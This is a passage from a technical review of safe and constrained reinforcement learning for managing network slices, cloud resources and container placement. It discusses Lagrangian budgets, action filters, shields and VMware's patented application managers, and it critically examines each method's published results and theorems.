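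Of the five algorithms, PPO had the most crashes and dropped calls during training, and PPO-PIDLag had the fewest. Long and Fraysse plot the running totals on scales that reach 350 crashes and 14,000 dropped calls, but they don't give exact figures. PPO-PIDLag almost stopped crashing machines after about 7,000 steps, or 11 batches. PPO was still causing crashes after 32,000 steps, when it had started to run fewer machines.

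PPO-PIDLag ran 60 machines on average and PPO-Lag ran 45, so spare capacity may explain part of the difference in crashes between them. PPO used more machines than PPO-Lag or IPO and still had more crashes, so spare capacity cannot explain its result.

However, the agents with a budget also received an early warning that PPO's reward does not include. Their cost starts to rise as soon as the attach rate passes 3.2, before a machine crashes. Some of the improvement could therefore come from this warning rather than the budget. Adding the same term to PPO's reward would have separated the two effects. Long and Fraysse report no repeated training runs and no separate test of the finished policies, so the best evidence about safety after training is that PPO-PIDLag's crash total stayed nearly flat.

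PPO-Lag also ran on a real Magma installation with up to five virtual machines and artificial traffic. It caused 6 crashes in 3,000 steps over 134 hours, or about one crash every 22 hours. At the same speed, the 48,000 steps of the simulated training would take almost three months.

PPO-Lag dropped far fewer sessions than DQN and D3QN, two agents without a budget. On Long and Fraysse's scale, dropped sessions averaged 0.001 for PPO-Lag, 0.07 for DQN and 0.079 for D3QN. PPO-Lag also used the fewest machines. Long and Fraysse did not run ordinary PPO on Magma, and they describe PPO-Lag's behaviour as safer exploration without saying whether the agent had already trained elsewhere. The six crashes show that a budget doesn't prevent every failure, but without crash counts for DQN and D3QN, we can't tell how many it avoided.

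### From a simulator to a real network

Mobile operators can divide one physical network into slices, each with its own share of resources and performance targets. One slice might carry video while another carries remote-control signals. An operator must give each slice enough capacity to meet its agreement with the customer, but any extra leaves less to sell. Lagrangian methods are still a common way to handle this trade-off, and *SliceFed* (2026) is a recent example.

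In *Constraint-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Resource Orchestration in Mobile Networks*, Liu, Choi and Han (2021) trained an agent with fixed penalties on a small, real test network. The network had three slices, each with a latency limit of 0.6 seconds. During learning, the slices met the limit only 57%, 23% and 43% of the time. The agent also often allocated more than 80% of a resource, although the remaining 20% was reserved for other users.

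Liu and colleagues' own system, SafeSlicing, uses the Lagrangian method to learn how heavily to penalize violations of the latency limit, because that limit applies to an average over a day. The capacity limit applies at every step, so they add a second neural network, the constraint network, which converts any allocation the agent proposes into one that should fit within 80% of each resource.

The constraint network spreads the agent's proposals over the whole permitted range. Cutting every excessive allocation back to 80% would be simpler, but many different proposals would then produce the same allocation, and the agent would learn nothing from trying them. In tests, proposed usage ran from about 20% to 260%, and the constraint network brought this down to between 18% and 80%. Because the network is trained, these results don't prove that it will handle every possible proposal correctly.

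SafeSlicing first trains in a simulator, which Liu and colleagues built from measurements of their test network. Simulator training alone was not enough in an earlier experiment, where a policy kept 90% of latencies below 0.73 seconds in the simulator but only 62% on the real equipment.

SafeSlicing had the same difficulty. After it had learned for 200 simulated days, latency rose above the limit when it moved to the test network. Another 100 episodes of learning there reduced latency to about 0.6 seconds. Each episode represents a day of 96 decisions, so 100 episodes would take more than three months on a live network that made one decision every 15 minutes. The service would be over its limit for part of that time. Liu and colleagues do not count these violations.

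They do give results for the period after learning:

| | Average resource use | Latency (limit 0.6 seconds) | Capacity violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSlicing | 34.3% | 0.60 ± 0.03 seconds | 0% |
| RCPO, a Lagrangian method | 42.8% | 0.70 ± 0.25 seconds | 12.7% |
| Fixed penalties | 47.1% | 0.71 ± 0.16 seconds | 12.4% |

The Lagrangian method did little better than fixed penalties when it had to handle both limits. The constraint network seems to account for much of SafeSlicing's advantage. SafeSlicing also settled right at the latency limit, because its reward favors using as few resources as possible. If latency varies evenly around 0.60 seconds, about half the measurements slightly exceed the limit. Liu and colleagues accept an error of 5%, but an operator with a strict limit would need to set the target lower.

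*OnSlicing* (2021), by the same team, limits violations during live learning more directly. In addition to a learned penalty for violations, it uses a rule-based policy that takes over when the agent's own policy seems likely to break the agreement. Average violations stayed near zero throughout online learning, with spikes of at most 1%, whereas an agent that learned from scratch began with very high violations.

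### When traffic or limits change

In *Generalizable Resource Scaling of 5G Slices using Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Sulaiman, Ahmadi and colleagues (2023) train their agent on a statistical model of a test network instead of on the live network. They argue that online learning is too slow, especially for short-lived slices. The model predicts service quality from the traffic and the bandwidth allocated. The service must deliver at least two images a second, and at most 10% of traffic may fall below that standard.

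A policy can meet a limit on average and still have a few very bad episodes, so Sulaiman and colleagues use an algorithm called WCSAC, which applies the limit to the average of the worst 10% of outcomes. Suppose that 5% of traffic falls below the standard in each of nine episodes and 45% in a tenth. The overall average of 9% is within the limit, but WCSAC's figure would be 45%, so the policy would fail. WCSAC still uses Lagrange multipliers, but applies them to this measure of risk instead of the overall average.

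They also train WCSAC on randomly generated traffic so that it doesn't depend on one pattern. The test uses a real traffic pattern from Milan, first at one to three users a second and then with two more users a second throughout.

| Agent | Training traffic | Bandwidth, normal traffic | Below standard, normal traffic | Bandwidth, heavier traffic | Below standard, heavier traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
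| PPO with tuned penalties | Milan pattern | 37.2% | 8.3% | 39.7% | 40.8% |
| CPO | Milan pattern | 37.2% | 8.42% | 39.4% | 44.5% |
| CPO with extra cost for bad episodes | Random | 52.5% | 1.06% | 53.9% | 8.98% |
| WCSAC | Random | 39% | 6.73% | 56% | 7.19% |
| Rule that allocates for the predicted peak | None | 50.8% | 1.01% | 77.7% | 0.995% |

PPO and CPO performed almost identically on the training traffic. Using a budget removed the need to tune the penalty but did not produce a better policy. Both went far over the limit on heavier traffic, so a policy that meets its budget in training may not do so in other conditions.

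Varied training and attention to bad episodes seem to matter more than the choice of algorithm, so the comparison probably overstates WCSAC's importance. PPO and CPO trained only on the Milan pattern, while WCSAC trained on random traffic. When CPO trained on random traffic with an extra cost for bad episodes, it also stayed within the limit. WCSAC still used less bandwidth than CPO on normal traffic, and much less than the rule on heavier traffic.

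With WCSAC, 30.4% of traffic fell below the standard under the worst network conditions that Sulaiman and colleagues tested. They tested it only on the statistical model, with one slice and one resource, so the results don't show how the policy would perform on a real network.

Operators may also change the limit. In *SafeSlice* (unrelated to SafeSlicing), Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein (2025) trained agents with a latency limit of 10 milliseconds for virtual-reality games, then tested some of them with a limit of 5. The reward includes a fixed, rather than learned, penalty for high average latency, and an action filter checks each decision. The filter uses a separate model to predict the latency that an allocation will cause. If the prediction is over the limit, the filter substitutes the closest allocation predicted to meet it.

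Nagib and colleagues compared SafeSlice with SAC-Lagrangian, which learns how heavily to penalize violations, and with an agent that had SafeSlice's reward but no filter. All three had trained beforehand and kept learning during the test, so the results include some violations from learning in new conditions. SafeSlice had up to 93.24% fewer violations than the other agents. SAC-Lagrangian did well only when both the traffic and the limit matched its training, because its policy and penalty were suited to those conditions and it could not adapt quickly enough to new ones. The agent without a filter broke its long-term limit in every type of test, so the filter was responsible for much of SafeSlice's success.

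A filter can adopt a new limit immediately, since only the number it compares with the prediction has to change. But it depends on accurate predictions. The typical error of SafeSlice's model was 4.42 on a latency scale from 0 to 50, almost as large as the stricter limit, and SafeSlice did worse under that limit. The published procedure also doesn't specify what to do if the model considers every allocation unsafe, which is most likely when the network is overloaded. The whole evaluation took place in simulation.

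### Mapping the safe settings first

Another approach is to find out which settings are safe before an agent starts optimizing. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks*, do this for the part of a mobile network that connects phones to the core. In a cloud radio access network, much of the signal processing runs as software on shared servers, and the operator must decide how much processor time each component gets. OnlineTune, covered in a later section, learns a similar safe region for database settings.

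The method, COL, first observes the running network and uses a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which others, to predict the effects of changing a setting. This gives an initial safe region of settings. COL then tries new settings inside the region, choosing those that would provide the most information for the least cost. After each trial, it updates its estimates and extends the region where the results support doing so.

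COL uses a statistical model called a Gaussian process, which gives a margin of uncertainty with every estimate. A setting is added to the region only if its estimated probability of meeting the network's requirements, minus the margin, is at least δ. With δ = 0.8, a setting with an estimate of 0.90 and a margin of 0.05 qualifies, but one with a higher estimate of 0.95 and a margin of 0.20 doesn't.

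Hammar and colleagues prove that, with probability at least α, every setting in the region has at least a δ chance of meeting the requirements. In their tests on real servers, δ was 0.8 and α was 0.7. A setting in the region could therefore fail up to one time in five, and there was up to a 30% chance that some settings in the region would fail more often.

An operator can demand more certainty, but this increases the margin, so fewer settings qualify. Hammar and colleagues write that setting α to 1 prevents all unsafe trials. Under their formula, however, that value makes the margin infinite, so COL would avoid unsafe trials only because it could not try any setting.

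The proof requires a correct causal graph, which had 220 variables and 367 connections for the test network. It also assumes that the observations are independent, that the effects of settings vary smoothly, and that the network's behaviour doesn't change over time. Engineers can often draw the graph from their knowledge of the system. The other assumptions are harder to satisfy, because consecutive measurements of a busy network are usually related and traffic changes throughout the day.

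Hammar and colleagues compared COL with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on a simple simulated service that had to respond within 50 milliseconds:

| | Unsafe trials, steady conditions | Unsafe trials, changing conditions |
|---|---|---|
| COL | 6.1 | 19.8 |
| CPO | 60,342 | 23,412 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 63,272 | 64,293 |

These methods have different aims, as Hammar and colleagues acknowledge. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian look for a policy that uses few resources, while COL only maps the safe settings and leaves optimization for later. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian also ran with mostly default settings. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that neither algorithm should learn from scratch on a live service.

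COL's totals are low partly because it made few trials. Each trial used between 0.5 and 4.5 units, and the stated budget for this example was 20 units, which allows at most 40 trials. If that budget applied to these runs, at least 15% of COL's trials were unsafe in steady conditions and about half in changing ones.

Hammar and colleagues also tested COL on real servers, using a complete 5G software network with simulated radio links. They left out CPO and PPO-Lagrangian because 60,000 trials would have taken more than 250 hours, and compared COL with a version that lacked the initial causal estimate. In one test, COL had to find processor allocations that kept data rates above 5 megabits a second and power use below 95 watts. The causal estimate made little difference, and COL needed several unsafe trials. The earlier observations covered only allocations from 0.6 to 1.0 processor cores,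 while the permitted range was 0.3 to 3.

The other test concerned the rule for moving phones from a busy base station to its neighbour. The causal estimate made COL about ten times as efficient, with almost no unsafe trials. But Hammar and colleagues had already varied the setting across its full range during a week of monitoring, so the observations covered every value that COL could choose. They do not count any violations from that week, which customers would have experienced on a live network.

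## George: placing containers without breaking placement rules

Most agents in the previous sections decide how much capacity a service gets, but each new copy of a service also needs a machine to run on. The copies usually run in containers, which package a program with everything it needs and give it a set share of processor time and memory. Garefalakis, Karanasos and colleagues (2018) report in *Medea* that the containers of long-running applications, such as databases and web services, run for hours to months, so a bad placement can last just as long.

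Operators therefore set placement rules, and breaking them does different kinds of damage:

- **Capacity.** A container on a machine without enough free memory or processor time may fail to start, or restart over and over.
- **Spreading.** Copies of one service should run on separate machines, so that a single failure doesn't stop all of them. In one Microsoft cluster, Garefalakis and colleagues found that usually under 3% of the machines in a group were unavailable, but that this sometimes jumped to 25% or even 100%.
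- **Separation.** Some applications slow each other down. When Garefalakis and colleagues let copies of a database share machines, throughput was 34% lower than when they kept them apart, and the 99th-percentile latency was up to 3.9 times as high.
- **Hardware.** A program that needs a particular graphics processor cannot run without it.
- **Staged release.** Operators often try a new version on a few machines first. If it spreads further, a fault in it affects more customers.

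Breaking these rules can raise throughput, so an agent that maximizes throughput may break them. In *Metis*, Wang, Weng and colleagues found that when an image-classification server shared a machine with Redis, an in-memory data store, the server's throughput rose by 147% and that of Redis fell by 13%. An operator who wants to keep the two apart for some other reason has to give up that gain.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *George*, describe a scheduler that treats some rules as hard and others as soft. It must never break a hard rule, while the share of containers that break soft rules must stay below a threshold h, such as 5%. For a group of containers, George looks for a list of machines A that will

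maximize performance(A)  subject to  soft violations(A) ≤ h  and  hard violations(A) = 0

Li and colleagues consulted engineers at Alibaba Cloud who operate thousands of long-running applications but guarantee every placement rule for only a handful of them.

For each new group of containers, George trains a policy in a simulator that predicts how fast each container will run beside its neighbours. Only the finished placement reaches the real cluster, so exploration cannot harm a live service.

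### Ruling out dead ends

A learned policy normally gives every machine some probability of being chosen, so even a well-trained one occasionally picks a forbidden machine. George removes forbidden machines before the policy chooses. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) call this kind of filter "action masking" in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

Considering one container at a time is not always enough, because placing one legally can leave no legal place for a later one. Suppose the ticket shop has to place a report generator, R, and two copies of its web program, W1 and W2. Machine 1 has two free slots and machine 2 has one. The web copies must run on different machines.

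The policy proposes machine 2 for R. The slot is free, so a simple capacity check would allow the placement. But W1 and W2 would then both have to go on machine 1, which would break the spreading rule.

George finds such dead ends with integer linear programming, a method for solving problems whose unknowns are whole numbers and whose rules are linear equations and inequalities. Let x(R,2) be 1 if R goes on machine 2 and 0 otherwise, and likewise for the other pairs. The rules are:

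- each container gets one machine: x(R,1) + x(R,2) = 1, and the same for W1 and W2
- machine 1 has two slots: x(R,1) + x(W1,1) + x(W2,1) ≤ 2
- machine 2 has one slot: x(R,2) + x(W1,2) + x(W2,2) ≤ 1
- the web copies stay apart: x(W1,1) + x(W2,1) ≤ 1 and x(W1,2) + x(W2,2) ≤ 1

Setting x(R,2) = 1 forces x(W1,1) and x(W2,1) to be 1, and their sum of 2 breaks the last rule. The solver finds that no solution exists, so George removes machine 2 from the choices for R. George repeats this test for every candidate machine each time it places a container.

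| Container | Machines that look legal now | Machines that pass the filter | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| W1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 1, chosen by the policy |
| W2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

This filter is enough to enforce the hard rules, even with an untrained policy. If the group has at least one legal placement, and every choice leaves at least one legal way to finish, then the last container can always be placed legally. This assumes that the operator has written down every rule and that George has accurate data on what is already running on each machine. If the cluster changes during training, George would have to check the placement again before using it.

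### Projecting the policy

George handles soft rules by changing the policy's parameters, whereas SafeSlice, in the previous section, replaces individual actions with the nearest permitted ones. George adapts a method from *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020), which updates the policy in two steps. The first step improves the reward and ignores the soft rules. The second step projects the resulting policy onto the set of policies whose expected violations are within the threshold, which means replacing it with the closest policy in that set.

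Suppose W1 is a new version of the web program that the shop would like to keep on machine 1 for now. This is a soft rule with a threshold of 5%. If W1 goes on machine 2, one container in three breaks a soft rule, so a policy that puts it there with probability p has an expected violation rate of p/3. The policy is within the threshold if p is at most 15%.

If p is 14% and machine 2 turns out to be faster, the reward step might raise p to 16.8%. The expected violation rate is then 5.6%, and the projection lowers p to 15%.

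George's published formula gives a different answer. Write θ for the policy's parameters, J for the old policy's expected violation rate, and a for the gradient of that rate, which measures how quickly violations rise as each parameter changes. With ordinary straight-line distance, the formula is

θ new = θ after reward step − a × max(0, [a · (θ after reward step − θ old) + max(0, J − h)] ÷ (a · a))

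If p is the only parameter, a is 1/3. The old policy is within the threshold, so the inner maximum is zero and the formula returns p to 14%. Yang and colleagues use J − h without the inner maximum, which lets expected violations rise as far as the threshold. As printed, George's formula blocks any increase in expected violations, even when the policy is well below the threshold.

A limit on the expected rate still allows bad individual placements. With p at 15%, most placements break no soft rule, but about one in seven has a violation rate of 33%. George avoids using these by recording the best simulated placement that meets the threshold and returning it at the end of training. This check enforces the threshold on the final placement, while the projection helps the agent find good candidates. The published algorithm doesn't specify what happens if no simulated placement qualifies.

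### What the theorems cover

Li and colleagues prove one theorem that limits how much reward an update can lose and another that limits soft violations. The second puts the new policy's expected violations at no more than

h + √2 × γ × ε × √(log(1 + κ)) ÷ (1 − γ)²

γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest cost change, both from CPO's bound in the previous section. The new term, κ, is the clipping limit used in George, which comes from PPO. If κ is 0.2, making a sampled action more than 1.2 times as likely as before doesn't improve the training objective any further.

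With κ = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the limit is h plus about 6,000 × ε. Like CPO's bound, it is useful only if ε is tiny, here below about 0.00016.

The theorem also needs conditions that it doesn't state. As printed, it applies to any two policies. If the old and new policies are identical, ε is zero, so the theorem would put every policy within the threshold. It can only hold for policies that the projection has brought within the limit. Yang and colleagues have a separate, looser bound for updates that start from a policy over the limit. Their projection also relies on small steps because it treats the constraint as a straight line.

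Clipping doesn't guarantee small steps either. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) found that PPO made some actions more than four times as likely in a single round of updates on almost every task they tried, although the clipping limit was 1.2 times. They also proved that two policies can differ without bound even when the change in the sampled action's probability stays within the limit. The theorems therefore give little assurance about soft rules in practice, and hard rules don't depend on them.

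### Tests on rented machines

Li and colleagues tested George on clusters of 9, 27 and 729 machines rented from Amazon. The seven applications included Redis, image processing, video analysis and two database workloads. Two hard rules limited each machine to eight containers in total and one from any single application. Two soft rules kept one application on half of the machines and another on 30% of them.

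The evaluation compared George with Medea, which uses integer programming to satisfy as many weighted rules as possible, and with two versions of Metis, an earlier learned scheduler. One version used a fixed penalty for violations, and the other was retrained with CPO.

On 27 machines, George broke no hard rules and kept soft violations under the 5% threshold. It handled 16% more requests per second than the fixed-penalty agent and 26% more than Medea, both of which exceeded the threshold. However, Li and colleagues tried only two penalty settings in this comparison, one that gave violations no weight and one that gave them 99 times as much weight as performance, so a moderate penalty might have done better.

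Another test treated all four rules as hard constraints. CPO never eliminated violations, even with a threshold of zero, while George had none at any point in training. This is direct evidence about safety during learning, although the violations would have happened in a simulator.

The tests made little use of George's ability to look ahead. There were seven applications, and each could place at most one container on a machine, so a machine that started empty could never reach its limit of eight. The other rules each concerned a single application, so placing one application could not block another. Checking each container separately would have worked equally well. The filter took less than 0.3 seconds per simulated group on 27 machines and less than 5 seconds on 729, but the solver could take longer when rules interact.

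George's main drawback is training time. Training from scratch to place 2,000 containers on 729 machines took more than six hours. Even when CPO had the same filter, though, George's updates took 40% less time on average, and the placements were similar.

Transfer learning, which reuses what a model learned on an earlier task, cut training time to under an hour. George copies all of an earlier policy network except its output layer, which it resets to random values. Performance and violations were about the same as with training from scratch. Medea took more than 16 hours and had either up to 23% lower throughput or up to 8.5 times as many violations, depending on how heavily it weighted the rules.

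An hour's wait is acceptable for a container that will run for months, but it is too long for the ticket shop at noon, when new replicas have to start within seconds or minutes.

*Agentic-Kube* (Hamzeh, 2026) describes a much faster learned scheduler, which is trained in advance and averaged at most 42 milliseconds per decision in tests on a real eight-machine cluster. It filters out machines without enough capacity, but only penalizes the agent for putting copies of a service together, which happened in 4.9% to 7.1% of placements. No containers had restart failures, partly because Kubernetes removes unsuitable machines before the agent chooses.

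### Why latency is harder to limit

A scheduler can check a placement rule before it acts because the information it needs is already available. It can count the containers on a machine and compare the memory a container requests with the memory that is free. But latency depends on requests that have not arrived yet and on how containers will compete for shared hardware. A latency filter therefore has to rely on a prediction, as SafeSlice's does, and some of the actions it approves will lead to excessive latency.

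Krasowski and colleagues explain that a hard guarantee requires a model of everything that could affect safety. Simple arithmetic is enough for a capacity rule, but a model for latency would need an upper limit on future traffic and on interference from other programs. George makes no such guarantee about speed. Its simulator predicts throughput from measurements under constant heavy load, and Li and colleagues left other traffic patterns for later work.

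Even placement rules are harder to guarantee once containers can be removed. In *Pod-Deployability in Kubernetes with Inter-Pod Affinity Constraints is PSPACE-Complete*, Giallorenzo, Mauro and Zavattaro (2026) describe a machine with room for two containers. Container B may start only where A is running, and C only where B is running. An operator can start A and then B, remove A, and start C. Each placement follows the rules, but B ends up running without A.

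Giallorenzo and colleagues show that Kubernetes can quickly check whether one placement is legal. They also consider whether a container could ever end up on a particular machine after a series of legal placements and removals. They prove that deciding this is PSPACE-complete when rules can require one container to run near another, which means no known method is fast in every case. The answer matters for security when, for instance, a program that handles private data must never run on an untrusted machine. The operator can avoid the problem by forbidding that machine outright, since a rule that doesn't depend on other containers still holds when they are removed.

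## VMware's application manager with filtered actions

George can check every placement because it makes only one kind of decision. An agent that manages a whole application may also partition disks, delete files, move data and create virtual machines, and each of these can go wrong differently. In July 2019 VMware, which sells software for running virtual machines, applied for a patent on such an agent. *Safe-Operation-Constrained Reinforcement-Learning-Based Application Manager* (Nag, Burk and colleagues, 2020) describes a manager that passes every proposed action through filters before the system carries it out. The patent, granted in June 2021, describes a design but reports no experiments, so evidence for the idea has to come from research on similar filters.

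### Why filter actions instead of deleting them

Nag and colleagues object to the simplest safeguard, removing a dangerous action from the agent's list, because the same action can be very valuable in one state and cause data loss or a crash in another. Suppose the ticket shop keeps two copies of its order database, and the agent may delete a copy to free disk space. A filter can let the agent delete the spare when the disk is nearly full but block it from deleting the only remaining copy, which would lose every order.

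The agent can't safely find the harmful combinations of state and action by itself. With 1,000 actions and 10,000 states, there are ten million combinations, and trying each one once would take almost five years at one decision every 15 seconds. The agent would also have to delete the last copy to learn that doing so is harmful.

The manager explores with an *epsilon-greedy* policy. It usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability ε, such as 0.1, it picks an action at random. At that rate, an agent making 5,760 decisions a day would pick at random about 576 times.

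### Checking known bounds

One type of filter compares an action with known limits. Nag and colleagues give the example of a command that splits a server's disk into two partitions. The operating system accepts any split, even one that leaves a partition with no space. But because of a bug in the managed system, a very small partition may cause server crashes or more widespread problems when the manager later takes certain other actions. The filter therefore replaces any size outside a set range with the nearest limit.

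The patent gives no values for the limits, but if they were 0.1 and 0.9 of the disk, the filter would leave a proposal of 0.4 unchanged, raise 0.02 to 0.1, and lower 0.97 to 0.9. If a dangerous action has no safe equivalent, the filter blocks it.

These bounds are the same in every state, so the agent can never choose very small partitions. That does no harm if nobody needs such partitions, but a fixed bound cannot allow the agent to remove a spare copy of a database while blocking it from removing the last one. Somebody also has to discover the bug before writing the filter, possibly through a crash.

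### Checking a prediction

The other type of filter depends on the state. The manager predicts its next observation from its current one and the proposed action, and the filter applies rules to that prediction. Nag and colleagues give three sample rules but don't say what the quantities in them are. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Prediction | What the filter does | Example for the ticket shop |
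|---|---|---|
| One value is above a threshold | Halves a number in the action until it is below a maximum | Memory will be over 90% full, so a proposal to add 40 replicas shrinks to 20, 10 and finally 5, which is below the maximum of 8 |
| One value is greater than another, and a third is above a threshold | Sets a number in the action to zero | Writes will outnumber reads and the disk queue will be long, so the amount of data to move becomes zero |
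| Either of two values is zero | Blocks the action | No working database or no backup will remain, so the agent may not delete a copy |

Operators can write filters as code or build them in a graphical interface. They group the filters into stacks, one for each type of action. Each filter in a stack works on the output of the one before it, and the check ends as soon as a filter blocks the action. A general stack, such as one for all disk commands, can also pass its output to a more specific one, such as one for partition commands.

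### From proposal to action

The full procedure combines both types of filter with a rule for finding alternatives:

1. The policy proposes an action. The manager notes p, the probability that the policy would choose it.
2. The bounds filters pass, change or block the action.
3. If they don't block it, the manager predicts the next observation, and the prediction filters pass, change or block the action.
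4. If any filter blocks the action, the manager removes it from the current choices and asks the policy for another.
5. If no actions remain, or the new action's probability is below p/h, where h is an adjustable setting, the manager does nothing. Otherwise it returns to step 2 with the new action.
6. Once an action passes all the filters, the manager issues it and restores the full list of choices.

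Suppose there are ten actions, ε is 0.1 and h is 10. The policy picks its top-ranked action with probability 0.91, so the threshold for alternatives is 0.091. If a filter blocks that action and the policy recalculates its probabilities, the second-best action has a probability of about 0.91 and qualifies. Each of the other eight has a probability of about 0.01, so if the policy randomly picks one of them, the manager does nothing. If the original proposal was random, the threshold is only 0.001, and any alternative qualifies.

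The manager does not check actions again after step 3, even though a prediction filter can change an action that the bounds filters have already approved. For example, if a prediction filter sets a partition size to zero, the manager issues a command that the bounds filter was meant to prevent. Operators could fix this by repeating the bounds check at the end, but the manager would also need a new prediction for the changed action, because the existing one describes the original.

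Doing nothing can also be harmful. If the ticket shop has three replicas at noon, the queue grows by 90 requests every second the manager waits.

The agent can also learn to propose forbidden actions if the manager gives blocked proposals the reward for doing nothing. Nag and colleagues expect that reward to be zero. In the reward function that Zhang and colleagues use for their autoscalers, every step scores below zero because replicas cost money. Under that function, a blocked proposal credited with zero would score higher than any permitted action. The patent mentions a special update for blocked actions but doesn't define it.

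### What VMware released

VMware released a reinforcement-learning agent that tuned customers' systems. Hawley introduced it as Project Magna in *Tech Preview Announcement*. It adjusted the caching and fast storage of vSAN, VMware's software for combining the disks of many servers into shared storage. Customers chose whether it should favour reading, writing or a balance of the two.

*Introducing Project Magna* (2019), a blog post by a VMware employee, says that with built-in safeguards the agent should "never make performance worse". When a reader asked how this worked, the author checked with the Magna team and replied that performance might temporarily regress while the agent started learning on a customer's system. VMware was working on guardrails to halt or reset the agent if it failed to find good settings in a reasonable time. When tests revealed an unexpected side effect, the developers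 changed the reward and tested again. Changing the reward is closer to the penalties described earlier in this report than to an action filter.

VMware released the service in 2020 as vRealize AI Cloud. According to VMware's product guide, it changed vSAN settings automatically, while a separate preview feature only recommended storage policies. StarWind's *What is VMware vRealize AI Cloud* describes a conservative and an aggressive mode. It also reports a four-server test in which write throughput rose by 18% and read latency fell by 40–84%. These figures don't measure how often a change made performance worse.

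Neither the product guide nor VMware's announcement of the beta version mentions action filters, so it is unclear whether the patented design reached customers. The service also did much less than the manager in the patent, as it tuned storage but did not delete files or partition disks. VMware has since stopped offering the cloud version of the operations software that included the service.

### Asking an administrator

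VMware filed another patent application with the same five inventors nineteen days after the first. *Administrator-monitored Reinforcement-learning-based Application Manager* (Nag, Yankov and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that proposes actions to a human administrator, who accepts or rejects them on a dashboard or phone.

Nag and colleagues argue that rules alone cannot make exploration safe. A random action might delete every copy of a critical file, or request 10,000 virtual machines at once, which could halt the application and run up a huge bill. The agent can't learn about the worst actions from rewards either, because the damaged system may no longer be able to send one. They conclude that it is practically impossible to write down all the criteria an administrator uses.

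They support this with an example of someone trying to infer the rules from a list of accepted and rejected commands. The inferred rules soon become absurd, and one accepts a number only if it is even. But the example leaves out the easiest way to learn the rules, which is to ask the administrator for a reason. A simple upper bound would stop the request for 10,000 machines, and a prediction filter could protect the last copy of a file. The argument is much stronger for hazards nobody has thought of, since no one can write a rule for those. An administrator might notice such a hazard when a strange proposal appears on the screen.

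Reviewing every proposed action would exhaust an administrator. At the ticket shop, the 576 random actions alone would require a review every two and a half minutes, day and night. The companion patent therefore allows some actions without review, such as adding or removing a single unit of a resource.

If the administrator rejects an action, the manager looks for another, up to a set number of tries. The administrator also has a limited time to answer. The operator can set the manager to always or never go ahead when that time runs out. Without either setting, the manager consults past decisions on the same command. If those are too few or too evenly divided, it uses decisions on similar commands, with stricter thresholds.

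This fallback can let through the unsafe actions that the filters were meant to block. The manager records how often administrators accepted a command but not the state of the system at the time. Suppose an administrator has approved deleting a database copy 20 times, always when a spare existed. If the manager next proposes the deletion when there is no spare, and nobody answers, those approvals still count in favour of deleting the last copy.

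A second version of the design also favours actions that administrators accept quickly. Quick acceptance may mean that an action is obviously safe, or that the administrator is tired and has stopped reading.

### Learning away from the live system

VMware's later work moved exploration out of the live system. In *Methods and Systems That Safely Implement Control Policies*, Vilcu, Rudy and colleagues (2024) train agents in simulators and special test environments. Once an agent goes live, it neither explores nor learns. It records what happens, and a twin agent elsewhere uses these records to improve the policy. The live agent also plans several steps ahead and works within action constraints and action budgets.

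This removes deliberate random actions from the live system, but the twin can learn only from actions that the live agent took. If the live agent never resizes a disk under heavy load, its records don't show what would happen. After the operator installs an updated policy, the policy may take such an action for the first time on the live system, with only the constraints and the planning to stop it. The planning uses neural networks to predict the next state and the reward, so it is least reliable for unfamiliar actions.

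VMware applied for this patent in October 2022. According to Prosecution Insights, a website that tracks patent applications, an examiner rejected the claims in October 2025 for covering an abstract idea, although he had found no earlier work that combined the same elements. The application was still pending in April 2026.

### Shields that plan ahead

The patent's filter predicts only one observation ahead, which is sometimes too late to prevent a violation. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues developed a filter, called a shield, that also blocks actions that might make a later violation unavoidable.

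One of their examples is a water tank that must never reach its capacity of 100 litres. When the inlet valve is open, up to 2 litres flow in each second, and there may be no outflow. To limit wear, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds each time it opens. Suppose the tank holds 97 litres and the agent proposes opening the valve. After one second the tank will hold at most 99 litres, so a filter that predicts only one second ahead would allow the action. But the valve must stay open for two more seconds, and the tank could overflow. The shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds at full flow can add 6 litres.

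To build a shield, a designer writes the safety rules in a formal language and supplies a simplified model of how the system can behave. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move the model allows. It finds every state from which the agent can stay safe forever, and the shield permits only actions that are sure to lead to one of those states. For the water tank, the game had 602 states and the algorithm took less than a second.

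A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, as George does, or correct its choice afterwards, as VMware's filters do. When the shield replaces an unsafe action, the training algorithm can either penalize the agent for proposing it or credit the proposed action with the reward its substitute earned. In both cases the agent may keep proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

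Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on grid worlds, a simulated car, a submarine video game and the water tank. Agents with a shield obeyed the safety rules throughout training, while the car without one was still crashing at the end. Shielded agents usually learned faster too. The method of correction also affected what agents learned. In one grid world, only an agent that ranked three choices and received no penalty for corrections found the best route. VMware does not define the update for blocked actions, and that update could have a large effect on what its manager learns.

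Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that the shield needs a model of when each action is unsafe. They argue that this knowledge is indispensable if safety depends on the state. The guarantee also holds only while the real system behaves as the model allows. If a leak drained the tank faster than the model's maximum, the tank could run dry even if the shield worked correctly.

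As the previous section explained, the designer of a shield for the ticket shop's latency would have to assume a maximum for future traffic. If that figure is low, the guarantee fails on a busy day, but a high figure forces the shop to keep all its replicas running.

### Learning what is unsafe

The designer may be able to learn part of the model from data. Dalal and colleagues, whose work on cooling equipment came up in the first section, add a *safety layer* that predicts how an action will change a measured quantity and then corrects the action as little as possible. The prediction is

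c(next state) ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a

where c is the quantity to limit, such as a temperature, a is the action as a list of numbers, and g(s) is the output of a neural network that estimates how strongly each part of the action affects c in state s. If C is the limit and μ(s) is the action that the policy proposes, the corrected action is

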